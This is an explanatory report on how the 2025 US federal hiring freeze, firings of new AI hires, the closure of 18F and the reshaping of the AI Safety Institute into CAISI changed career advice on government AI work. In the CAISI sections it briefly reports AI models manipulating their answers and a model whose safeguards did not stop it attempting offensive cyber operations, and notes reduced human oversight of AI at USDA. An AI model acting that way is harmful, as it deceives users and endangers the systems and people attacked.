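# How the 2025 federal hiring freeze and job cuts changed career advice on US government AI work

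## How did people enter federal AI work, and what did the 2025 freeze and firings change?

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Donald Trump barred US federal agencies from filling most vacant civilian posts. Within a month, agencies were firing people they had recently hired, including many of the AI specialists the previous administration had recruited. By September 2026, the government had about 258,000 fewer employees than on the day of the order. These events undermined career advice that had become more common over several years, that people worried about the risks of advanced AI should consider working for the US government.

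That advice came partly from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career guidance to people who want their work to do as much good as possible, and partly from the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a public discussion site for a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. The case for working in government was that federal agencies have power over AI. Most leading AI companies are American, so these agencies can regulate them, restrict exports of the chips they depend on, buy their products and test their models. Few people inside the agencies knew the technology well, so a newcomer who did could hope to have influence early. A few years in government also build career capital (skills, contacts and credentials) that a person keeps after leaving.

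### The ways in

The standard way into federal AI work is a competitive civil service job. An agency advertises the job on USAJobs, the government's hiring site, assesses eligible applicants against common criteria, and chooses from the best qualified. The person hired is formally nonpartisan and stays on when the president changes.

Agencies fill excepted service posts outside that process, under lettered schedules. Schedule A covers jobs for which ordinary competitive examining is impractical, such as lawyers' jobs, and agencies have also used it to hire technologists for fixed terms. Schedule C covers confidential and policy jobs close to senior officials. These jobs go to political appointees, who normally leave with the administration. Other political appointees, such as cabinet secretaries, need a presidential appointment and often a Senate vote.

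Engineers and designers could also join on fixed terms of a few years through the US Digital Service, part of the Executive Office of the President, or 18F, a technology team that the administration closed in 2025. Others entered through policy fellowships, which train people and place them in an agency, a congressional office or a think tank for a fixed period. An outside body often pays the salary, so some fellows work in an agency without taking a federal appointment.

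President Joe Biden's administration tried to speed up federal AI hiring with a recruitment drive called the National AI Talent Surge. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) notes that a national commission on AI had already described an "alarming talent deficit" in 2021, and that Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration, had lamented the pull of private-sector wages. By October 2024 the White House reported having hired 250 AI practitioners. The task force in charge planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025, a period that overlaps slightly with the earlier count.

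Many of these jobs had little to do with governing AI. The TIME article *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) describes recruits who used AI to cut waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. There were therefore fewer openings in AI policy or safety than the size of the surge suggests, though the surge did show that agencies could hire technical people in some numbers when the White House pushed them to.

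### The freeze, step by step

The order of 20 January 2025 stopped agencies from filling vacant civilian posts or creating new ones, and called for a plan within 90 days to shrink the workforce, according to *Executive order on "Hiring Freeze"* by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. On 11 February Trump also ordered agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left. In April he extended the freeze to 15 July, and on 7 July the memorandum *Ensuring Accountability and Prioritizing Public Safety in Federal Hiring* (2025) extended it to 15 October.

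The freeze had many holes. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, listed them for the July extension in *Frequently Asked Questions Extended Federal Civilian Hiring Freeze*:

- military personnel;
- posts related to immigration enforcement, national security or public safety;
- posts in the Executive Office of the President;
- posts that require presidential appointment or Senate confirmation;
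- non-career posts in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal management, and Schedule A and Schedule C posts;
- officials hired for temporary government organisations, and other non-career staff whom a presidential appointee approves;
- posts that affect Social Security, Medicare, or veterans' healthcare or benefits.

A department head could also approve an individual hire in writing, and the hire could go ahead one business day after OPM received a copy.

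Trump replaced the expiring freeze on 15 October 2025 with an order that has no end date, *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025). Agencies still may not fill a vacancy except as the order allows or the law requires. Each agency must now set up a Strategic Hiring Committee to approve every vacancy it fills, and write an Annual Staffing Plan in coordination with OPM and the White House budget office. The heads of those two offices, Vought and Kupor (2025), wrote in *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* that the committees should have five to nine members, with a non-career official in the chair and a majority of non-career appointees. Committees should also use their own judgment instead of deferring to the managers who ask for staff. The one-for-four ratio still applied to an agency, but only until it submitted its staffing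 plan.

Government Executive's *Trump's latest order requires strategic plans reflective of presidential 'priorities'* (2025) described the order as effectively an indefinite extension of the freeze and raised the concern that it could politicise the hiring of career staff. The order's text fits both readings. For someone to be hired into an ordinary career job, a group led by political appointees now had to agree that the job should exist.

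The October order also changed the exemptions. It lists Schedule C and the new Schedule G, which Trump created in July for policy staff who leave when the president does, but it no longer lists Schedule A.

| Way in | July to October 2025 | After 15 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive civil service post | Closed, unless in an exempt field or approved by the agency's leadership | Needs approval from a hiring committee or department head, unless in an exempt field |
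| Schedule A post | Exempt | No longer exempt by name |
| Political appointment | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fixed-term technology post | Closed whatever its length, unless under Schedule A or in the Executive Office of the President | Same approvals as other posts, unless in the Executive Office of the President |

Political appointment was the only route that stayed fully open, and it suited only people willing to serve this administration openly. For everyone else, the main exception to the freeze was national security work. The scope of that exception was negotiable, since agencies had to consult the Office of Personnel Management on which posts counted. The effect on fellowships is less clear. The rules govern appointments to federal posts, so as worded, they did not cover fellows employed by outside organizations, though an agency still had to want the fellow.

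### Why new AI staff were the easiest to fire

While the freeze limited new hiring, the firings of February 2025 removed many people who had recently joined. The firings fell on probationary employees because the first year or two of a federal job is treated as the last stage of hiring. During that period, a manager can end the appointment with little procedure, and the employee can appeal only on narrow grounds. An established civil servant normally gets advance notice, a chance to reply and a right of appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' challenges to dismissal. A reduction in force, the formal way to abolish posts, follows separate rules that give weight to length of service and military service.

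OPM began preparing for the dismissals on the administration's first day. In a memo on 20 January, it told agencies to identify their probationary staff and noted that these employees had limited appeal rights, FEDweek reported. On 14 February, according to an EPI timeline, OPM directed agencies to dismiss certain probationary employees by the end of 17 February. More than 25,000 people across the government lost their jobs.

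The cuts hit AI specialists hard because they had been hired recently. TIME's count of more than 200 recruits covers Biden's last 18 months in office, so none of them had served two years by February 2025. Excepted service staff usually need two years to gain full appeal rights, and recruits in competitive posts were normally still on probation if they had started after February 2024. Former Biden officials told Bennett that the new administration had fired most of the group, but no official count confirms this. Their account is plausible given the recruits' limited job protections and the plans to dismiss 497 probationary staff at NIST, which houses the government's AI testing body.

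### The firings in court

Unions, nonprofits and states sued, and at first they won. Judge William Alsup, in California, paused further dismissals at six agencies at the end of February. OPM then revised its January memo to deny that it had ordered the firings. On 5 March the Merit Systems Protection Board told the Department of Agriculture to temporarily reinstate about 6,000 people. On 13 March Alsup ordered the six agencies to reinstate the workers they had fired. Michigan Public (2025) reported that, at the hearing before this order, he challenged the claim that each agency had made its own decision. Judge James Bredar, in Maryland, ordered reinstatements at 18 agencies in a case that 19 states and the District of Columbia had brought.

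These orders held for less than a month. On 8 April the Supreme Court paused Alsup's order because the nonprofits that sued lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A day later the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the Maryland order for a similar reason. Neither court decided whether the firings were lawful. Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) concluded that most of the fired workers were back where they had started. In September the Fourth Circuit told the lower court to dismiss the states' case, as Bloomberg Government's *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers* (2025) reported.

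On 12 September 2025, Alsup ruled on the substance of the case, holding that OPM had no power to direct other agencies' firings and had acted unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). Michigan Public's *A judge ruled their firings were illegal* (2025) reports that he did not order reinstatement because he expected the Supreme Court to overrule him and thought too much time had passed. Instead, agencies had to amend the workers' personnel files to state that they were not dismissed for poor performance. That correction has some value for someone with a career ahead of them, though it came seven months after the firings.

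By late August 2026, the government had asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Alsup's ruling, arguing that OPM had acted within its authority and that the workers were "simply out of luck" (quoted in Law360, *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*). Other workers have argued that their firings were really reductions in force, which would entitle them to the protections of that procedure. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that it had no jurisdiction over such a claim from former Interior and Homeland Security staff, who took the question to the Federal Circuit, another appeals court, in July 2026 (Doubleday, 2026, *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*).

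In the newest ruling on federal firings, from October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman in New York rejected the administration's broader argument that the president's constitutional authority overrides the Civil Service Reform Act, the 1978 law behind most career protections (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). The ruling matters most for established staff. It offers much less to new hires, because the civil service rules themselves give them little protection.

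### New rules for those who apply

Applicants are now also subject to the Merit Hiring Plan, which the White House and OPM issued on 29 May 2025. The October order applies the plan to all hiring that the order covers. The plan introduced four essay questions, one of which asked how applicants would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, called this question a test of political affiliation and urged the Office of Special Counsel, which polices federal employment law, to act against it.

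OPM played down the essays within weeks. FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Freeze Extended; OPM Deemphasizes Essay Importance in Hiring* quotes an email in which OPM told personnel chiefs to treat the essays like a cover letter and said that answers "are not scored or rated". This made the question matter much less. But the plan also calls on agency leaders to help select candidates, so a political appointee may still read an unscored essay. Who sits on the hiring committees probably matters more to a nonpartisan applicant than the essay does.

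Job security after hiring has also weakened, especially in policy work. An order that Trump signed on his first day provides for moving "policy-influencing" career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. People in these posts keep their career status but lose the usual procedures for contesting dismissal. In 2025 OPM estimated that about 50,000 posts would move, and it has since issued guidance and required agencies to identify them. A civil servant who drafts AI rules or advises officials on them is clearly more likely to be moved than an engineer who maintains a benefits website. In July 2026 OPM and the Merit Systems Protection Board jointly proposed further changes to the rules on removals and appeals for the wider workforce. Protect Democracy's *The Civil Service Archive* catalogues these proposals.

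### What limits apply in late 2026

The October 2025 order still governs federal hiring, though news reports now often describe the freeze as over. NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again* (2026) reported that Trump had "largely lifted" it. Agencies still need permission to fill a vacancy, and Kupor's *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, a memo of 30 July 2026, told them to keep their hiring committees and to submit plans for the coming fiscal year by 30 September. But permission has become easier to get. Agencies posted over 104,000 jobs on USAJobs in the first five months of 2026, up from about 68,900 in the last five months of 2025.

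Getting in has become easier still for technical and junior applicants. In a memo, OPM director Kupor asked agencies to reserve posts and money for AI, data science and cybersecurity staff, and set a government-wide target that at least 33% of external hires be early in their careers. He also asked agencies to place new jobs outside the Washington area where they can, which is awkward for anyone who wants to be near policymakers. He suggested recruiting through CyberAICorps, a scholarship scheme whose graduates owe the government a period of service, and the US Tech Force, which hires technologists for two-year tours (Nextgov, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026).

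Tech Force looks like a successor to the Biden drive. It pays better than most entry-level government work but started slowly. At its launch in December 2025, OPM advertised salaries of roughly $130,000 to $195,000 and aimed for 1,000 hires by the end of March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). By mid-2026 it had hired 125 people, NOTUS reported. About 20,000 government technology workers had left in 2025. In November 2026, Kupor appeared with the transportation secretary at Texas Christian University and urged students to consider federal careers. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest*, contrasted this pitch with the administration's own cuts.

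Figures for the size of those cuts vary because some count everyone who left and others subtract new hires. At the end of 2025, OPM expected about 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires for the year. It described more than 90% of the departures as voluntary or ordinary turnover. A government watchdog put the net fall in 2025 at nearly 256,000, or 11.3% (Rowland, 2026, *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved*). OPM's *Workforce Changes* dashboard showed a net loss of 258,108 between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, with some defence data incomplete. Nearly all of the net loss therefore came in the first year. Later figures may be harder to check. On 1 December, Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website* that the agency had disabled public access to two dashboards while it reviewed their data.

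The federal workforce is no longer shrinking quickly, but hiring has not returned to normal. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, Haddad (2026) analyzed OPM's monthly files through August and found that people were leaving at about the usual rate, while hiring was about a quarter below its usual rate. Hiring varied widely between agencies. The Treasury, for example, had made about 200 permanent hires in a period when it would usually make more than 6,000. An applicant's chances in 2026 depend heavily on which agency, and even which team, the job is in.

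## What happened to the government's technology and AI testing teams?

Before 2025, a technologist who wanted to work in the federal government for a few years would probably have considered 18F or the US Digital Service, two teams that built software for other agencies. Someone worried about advanced AI would have considered the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tested AI models. The Trump administration closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. It kept AISI but changed its name and mission, and the institute went through several leaders in quick succession.

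### 18F

18F was a consultancy inside the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property, purchasing and technology for the rest of the government. The Obama administration launched it in March 2014. For a fee, its engineers and designers helped agencies buy and build digital services. By its tenth anniversary it had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*. It redesigned a Justice Department website on disability rights law and helped the tax authority build Direct File, a free online filing system that had reached 25 states.

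Auditors had also found that in its early years 18F broke federal rules and cost GSA more than it earned in fees. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that agencies had received false assurances that Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, met a federal standard for checking identity. According to Federal News Network, 18F had since won back some of its customers' trust.

The closure had little to do with those audits. In early February 2025 Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting drive known as the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), reposted a description of 18F as a "far left government computer office" and wrote that the team had been "deleted", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F*. The formal decision came at about 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March, when Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla employee who ran GSA's technology division, emailed the staff that 18F was "non-critical"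 and that the order came from the top of both GSA and the administration.

Shedd cited the president's February orders on shrinking the workforce and an instruction to GSA to cut "non-essential consulting". GSA had defined such consulting as contracts that produced only reports, research, coaching or the like, which poorly described a team that wrote working software. Staff seem to have lost their government email at once, and they phoned one another in the middle of the night to find out what had happened, according to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*. Their unfinished work included improvements to weather.gov, the public forecasting site.

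Most accounts put the number dismissed at 85 to 90, though Biometric Update's *Chaos and consequences in Trump's government-wide digital overhaul* gives 70. GSA used a reduction in force to remove the whole team, including people who had been there for years, so those dismissed were not mainly new recruits on probation. Length of service normally counts in a worker's favour, but it helps much less when an entire team is cut.

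Eighty former employees, nearly everyone who lost a job, filed a class-action appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board on 28 May 2025. They argued that Musk and DOGE had unlawfully targeted them and that GSA had not followed the rules for a reduction in force, as Heckman (2025) reported in *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE*.

Former 18F staff had few places left to go in GSA. Shedd warned in March that he would cut the technology division by half. Layoff notices followed in April, affecting 200 or more people by internal estimates. Shedd promised to keep only a few programs, including Login.gov and FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use. The investor Mark Cuban offered to back the former 18F staff if they started a consultancy.

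### The Digital Service and the US Tech Force

The US Digital Service was founded the same year as 18F and did similar work from the Executive Office of the President. Trump housed DOGE there and renamed it the US DOGE Service. Forty of its employees were then laid off and 21 resigned in protest, according to Biometric Update. Vivian Graubard, a founding member of the Digital Service, warned publicly that shortcuts in vetting DOGE's engineers could expose agencies to insider threats.

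Posts in the Executive Office of the President were exempt from the hiring freeze, so the renamed Digital Service could keep recruiting engineers when most agencies could not. But engineers who joined would be working for DOGE, and many people who had once been attracted to the Digital Service did not want that. In 2026 NOTUS reported that DOGE was officially ending.

Losing 18F and the Digital Service did little direct damage to the government's oversight of AI, because neither team regulated AI companies, tested their models or wrote AI policy. But it removed a way for technologists with no government background to enter government, work alongside technical colleagues and learn how agencies operate. An engineer could have used that experience to move into AI policy later. The loss may also do indirect harm, since agencies that buy AI products need staff who can judge whether the products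 work.

The US Tech Force, the administration's attempt to hire technologists again, had not made up for these losses by mid-2026. It had recruited 125 people, fewer than the roughly 150 that 18F and the Digital Service together lost in early 2025.

The program's tours last two years, so a recruit hired into the excepted service would leave at about the time they gained full appeal rights. The program suits someone who wants government experience and a good salary for a while, and has a plan for what comes next. It is not a replacement for a civil service career, and its terms don't direct recruits towards AI safety.

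### AISI: the forecast and the outcome

The Commerce Department created AISI in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced AI systems and develop standards for them. It relied on AI companies, which had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models.

By mid-February 2025, AISI's prospects looked poor. On his first day in office, Trump had repealed Biden's executive order on AI, from which the institute had grown. AISI's leader had left early in February, and its staff had been left out of an international AI summit in Paris. Then, on 19 February, an Axios *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that AISI was "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, reported that up to about 500 people could be dismissed, but that officials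 had not settled the scope and AISI staff "could also face cuts". Some NIST employees had already been told in person to expect dismissal.

The dismissals came on Monday 3 March, and they were much smaller.

| | Forecast, 19 February 2025 | Outcome, 3 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals across NIST | 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers | 73, all on probation |
| Semiconductor offices | 57% of staff working on incentives and 67% of those working on research and development | 42 people |
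| AISI | "Gutted" (Axios); "could also face cuts" (Bloomberg Government) | No technical staff dismissed anywhere in NIST |

NIST had fired about a seventh of the number forecast, and it is not clear why. Judge Alsup had issued his first ruling against the firings in the meantime, but it did not cover NIST. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* quotes one dismissed worker's complaint that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it". Axios reported that NIST kept some semiconductor staff because it was still paying out money to companies.

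The statement that no technical staff at AISI lost their jobs is reassuring, but it comes from unnamed sources and is incomplete. It doesn't cover the institute's policy and operations staff, some of whom could have been among the 73, or people who resigned because they expected to be fired. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, mentions departures from the center but gives no number. The forecast of mass dismissals at AISI was wrong, but it is unknown how many people left or never applied because of it.

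### From AI safety to standards and national security

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST (ARI, 2025, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

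The new mission made rivalry with other countries a high priority. In a statement reprinted by Texas Border Business, the department told CAISI to assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden backdoors in those of adversaries. It also told CAISI to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology, a task very different from the work many AISI staff had joined to do.

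Much of the technical work continued, however. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, described evaluations of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons research, and work on making AI agents harder to hijack. Leading companies still volunteered their most capable models for testing before release. Most of this work matched the concerns of people who worry about catastrophic misuse of AI, even though it was classed as national security. The president's AI Action Plan had given CAISI 17 tasks.

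CAISI was also hiring software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cyber and biological security, and people who knew how to measure AI systems rigorously. It offered jobs in San Francisco as well as Washington, which helps in recruiting from AI companies. Applicants could join through ordinary federal hiring, as guest researchers, or through collaborations with nonprofits. The last two routes may not require a federal appointment, so they could avoid some of the hiring controls.

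Money was the main practical limit. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would pay about 50 people at $195,000, the top of the Tech Force salary range, with nothing left for computing. CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times as much funding.

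Both parties in Congress want to give CAISI more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it needs closer to $100 million, and he proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it. At a hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that the center could use more resources. He said that people able to test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty".

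### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but it reversed the decision days later. Mitchell's sources said the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, while the Associated Press reported that the department had hired and then fired him.

A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The most likely explanation is that Burns had last worked at Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared a "supply chain risk to national security". No official has confirmed the connection. Still, the episode is a warning to anyone who hopes to move from an AI company into a senior federal job, because Burns's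 technical standing did not protect him, and a dispute in which he may have had no part could have been enough to end his appointment.

The department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He was a safer choice politically, but he resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his existing job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November the center still had no permanent director.

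### The order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI, then led by Fall, to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while they put a new executive order on AI into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

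Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, at the end of June, asking that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models, such as the evaluation of China's DeepSeek V4 that NIST lists among its spring work. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained to Lutnick that CAISI no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers.

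Some CAISI findings still reached the public, at least when a foreign partner was involved. Khanna's own letter quotes a July evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

A halt on publishing affects researchers as well as the public, because researchers' reputations depend largely on what they publish. Someone who spends two years testing unreleased models at CAISI will learn things that few outsiders know, but may have little to show a later employer. The contacts and experience are still valuable, though more so for someone who plans to stay in national security than for someone returning to academia.

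### Closer to the White House

In the autumn, CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Control of the center was also shifting toward the White House. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the planned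 move. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could turn out to be right, but so far there is more evidence for the critics' view, because publishing has paused and the extra money has not arrived. The center does have a part in the administration's plans for testing frontier models before release. It is less certain how much influence its findings will have, because in September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

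## What were federal AI workers and applicants advised to do?

80,000 Hours kept recommending federal AI work through the freeze and the firings. It had advised against starting in a junior agency job since at least 2023, before the cuts. After the cuts, it gave more weight to job insecurity. It still recommended fellowships to newcomers, and these had become more useful because an outside organization could pay the fellow. Current government employees had less guidance, and the most direct advice for them was a single reply that 80,000 Hours published in early 2025.

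### The advice before the cuts

80,000 Hours gave its earlier advice in *Working in US AI policy* (2019), which it revised in July 2023. It cited the government's power over AI, the government's shortage of experts, and the large decisions that individual officials can affect. It also said that government experience would help someone who later moved to another problem, such as preventing pandemics.

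In the article, 80,000 Hours estimated that roughly 200 people would need to start government careers to produce the 20 or more senior officials it wanted who understood advanced AI. It guessed that a typical entrant had about a 10% chance of reaching a senior post, which depends on people staying in government long enough to be promoted. If dismissals and political obstacles halved that chance to 5%, about 400 people would need to start. The cuts could therefore mean that the field needs more entrants, even though each has less reason to join.

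Even in 2023, 80,000 Hours expected the typical person on this path to have little effect, and recommended it because a few might have a very large one. Because promotion from an entry-level executive branch job is slow, it advised applicants to get a law degree or a relevant master's first, or to enter through a fellowship or a job in Congress, rather than take whatever agency job was open. It also preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior job in Washington.

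### A federal employee asks whether to leave

In early 2025 a reader with almost four years in federal AI governance wrote to 80,000 Hours for advice. The reader had doubts even before the cuts, because they had no leadership role and were unsure how much they could do to uphold responsible AI practices. They were also interested in food systems and had considered a sideways move to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Now they wondered whether to spend at least the next four years in the private or nonprofit sector, or to stay in their federal career until they were forced out.

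Two months into 2025, the adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor* thought staying in government could be worth it if the reader was able to. The adviser reasoned that US AI policy might be the most important means of reducing catastrophic risks from AI in the near future. Few government staff understood those risks well, and the political climate might make the shortage worse, so the reader's experience was valuable even without a leadership post. The adviser expected some of the chaos to continue, but also "some gradual stabilisation in the government".

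The adviser said that if the reader stayed, they should guard against burnout, seek support from people in a similar position, friends or a therapist, and not make themselves miserable in a job they could not sustain. If they left, there were openings at the research organisation RAND, the Brookings Institution think tank and the Secure AI Project, though other departing federal staff might be competing for them. The adviser was less keen on a move to USDA, because the reader would be leaving an important field they knew for a department that might be no more stable.

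The doubt about USDA was well founded. The department had recently fired about 6,000 people and then had to reinstate them temporarily. In October 2026, a USDA technology official said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning to have a person oversee what an AI system does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The move might not have been possible anyway, because USDA would have had to fill a vacancy, which the freeze ruled out for most jobs. The adviser did not mention this.

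The forecast of stabilisation was roughly right about staff numbers, though stabilising took most of a year. OPM had been "busily reversing course" on the reductions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025, then set up a shared pool of project managers and a recruitment network for early-career applicants in five kinds of job. Staff at the government's AI testing center had less stability, since the center still had no permanent director in November 2026.

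The reply did not really answer the reader's main doubt, which was whether they could make a difference. A shortage of experts makes each one more valuable only if officials use their expertise. The reply also left out the reader's legal position. After almost four years, the reader had probably finished probation, so they were safer than most of the Biden administration's AI recruits. But they could still have lost their job in a reduction in force, as 18F's long-serving staff did on 1 March.

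### The advice after the cuts

By November 2025 political appointees controlled most federal vacancies. 80,000 Hours still listed federal agencies among the five kinds of institution where it thought people could do most about AI, and named Commerce and Defense as especially promising departments. In *The US AI policy landscape*, it described agency hiring as slow, opaque and bureaucratic, a complaint much older than the freeze, and noted that fellowships can bypass many of the usual hurdles. In a footnote, it attributed to "some analysts" the view that the administration might be vetting career applicants for their politics. That warning should have been more prominent for people applying to ordinary agency jobs, since political appointees now approved most vacancies.

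The guide also advised people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years to choose quicker routes, such as fellowships, congressional jobs and shorter master's degrees. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had presented law school as one of the best preparations for government. This change came from expectations about how fast AI would advance, and would have made sense even without the cuts.

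By June 2026, 80,000 Hours had published another career review, the undated *AI policy in the US government*. It again recommended federal work, which "may be the best way for you to have a social impact" if you're suited to it, but now listed low job security and high turnover among the main drawbacks, near the top of the review. It generally advised against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step, except for people who already had a lot of career capital from elsewhere.

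| Date | View of federal work | Ways to start | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | One of the best options for suitable Americans | AI company, fellowship, graduate degree or Congress; not an entry-level agency job | Slow promotion, low pay, little impact for most people |
| Early 2025 | Staying could be worth it | Not discussed | Job insecurity, burnout |
| November 2025 | Agencies among the five best kinds of institution | Fellowship or Congress for those who want influence soon | Slow and bureaucratic hiring |
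| By June 2026 | Still recommended | Fellowship, internship, think tank or campaign; not a low-level civil service job | Low job security, turnover, burnout, risk of doing harm |

80,000 Hours was already warning about junior jobs in 2023, before the firings, and in 2026 it gave the same reason, that reaching a senior post from the bottom takes too long. The firings fell hardest on new staff, which added a second reason to be wary of those jobs.

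80,000 Hours changed its view of AI companies less obviously. The 2026 review presents jobs there as a way to gain expertise and credentials, and does not repeat the old preference for them over jobs in Washington. 80,000 Hours seems to have raised its opinion of government relative to industry as government jobs became less secure. By August 2026, it had added a notice to the 2023 article directing readers to the November 2025 guide.

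### Reasons to stay and reasons to go

The case for staying depends on the scarcity of AI expertise. If an office has ten people who understand advanced AI and five leave, each of the other five handles more of the decisions that need this knowledge, and senior officials have fewer people to ask. By this argument, losing like-minded colleagues is a reason to stay, even though it would make many people want to leave.

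The next four years may also matter more than a typical four years. One EA Forum writer saw a solid chance that AI as capable as people at most work would arrive during Trump's presidency, and thought that many people in AI governance had been planning for another Democratic administration. If that is right, someone who leaves until the next president takes office could miss the decisions they joined government to influence. Leaving was also hard to undo in 2025, because someone who resigned in March could return only if an agency filled a vacancy.

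The main objection is that hostile leaders may ignore their experts. Federal employees who spoke to 80,000 Hours for the 2023 article had more often helped by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by getting good ones adopted. An administration that moves fast may make more such mistakes, so careful experts could have more to do. But they can help this way only when the harm is unintended. Officials may welcome a warning that a draft rule would not achieve what they want, but the warning won't help if they want the result that the expert fears. Policy staff who keep objecting may also have less protection than before, if the administration has moved their posts into Schedule Policy/Career.

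Staying can also be exhausting. We the Builders' *One year since*, written by civic technologists, describes colleagues still in government as "exhausted, burnt out, and facing retaliation". It also reports constant demands to justify their performance and requests to do unethical work. This is testimony from critics of the cuts, and it doesn't show how common these experiences were, but it fits the adviser's early warning about burnout. Burnout also matters for the scarcity argument, because an expert too worn out to do the job well adds little, even when there are few others.

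Political vetting mainly affects people who want to join or move up. The EA Forum post *Considerations around career costs of political donations* notes that donations to candidates are public and that many people who went into policy regret donating. Agencies traditionally ignored donations when hiring civil servants, but the post presents the Trump administration as a departure from that practice. 80,000 Hours has long warned that association with one party can close off jobs under the other. The newer worry is that this could also apply to career posts, not only political ones.

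Others objected on moral grounds. In April 2025 a federal policy worker wrote to a Vox advice column, published as *I'm doing good work in my government job. Should I quit anyway?* (Samuel, 2025). The worker strongly disagreed with the administration and did not want to be complicit, but believed their own work was good and valuable. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding?*, another Forum post, starts from the harsher premise that the Republican Party under Trump is no longer substantially committed to democracy, and calls it naive to think the administration retains some good faith. Someone who agrees will find it harder to judge a useful job separately from the government it serves.

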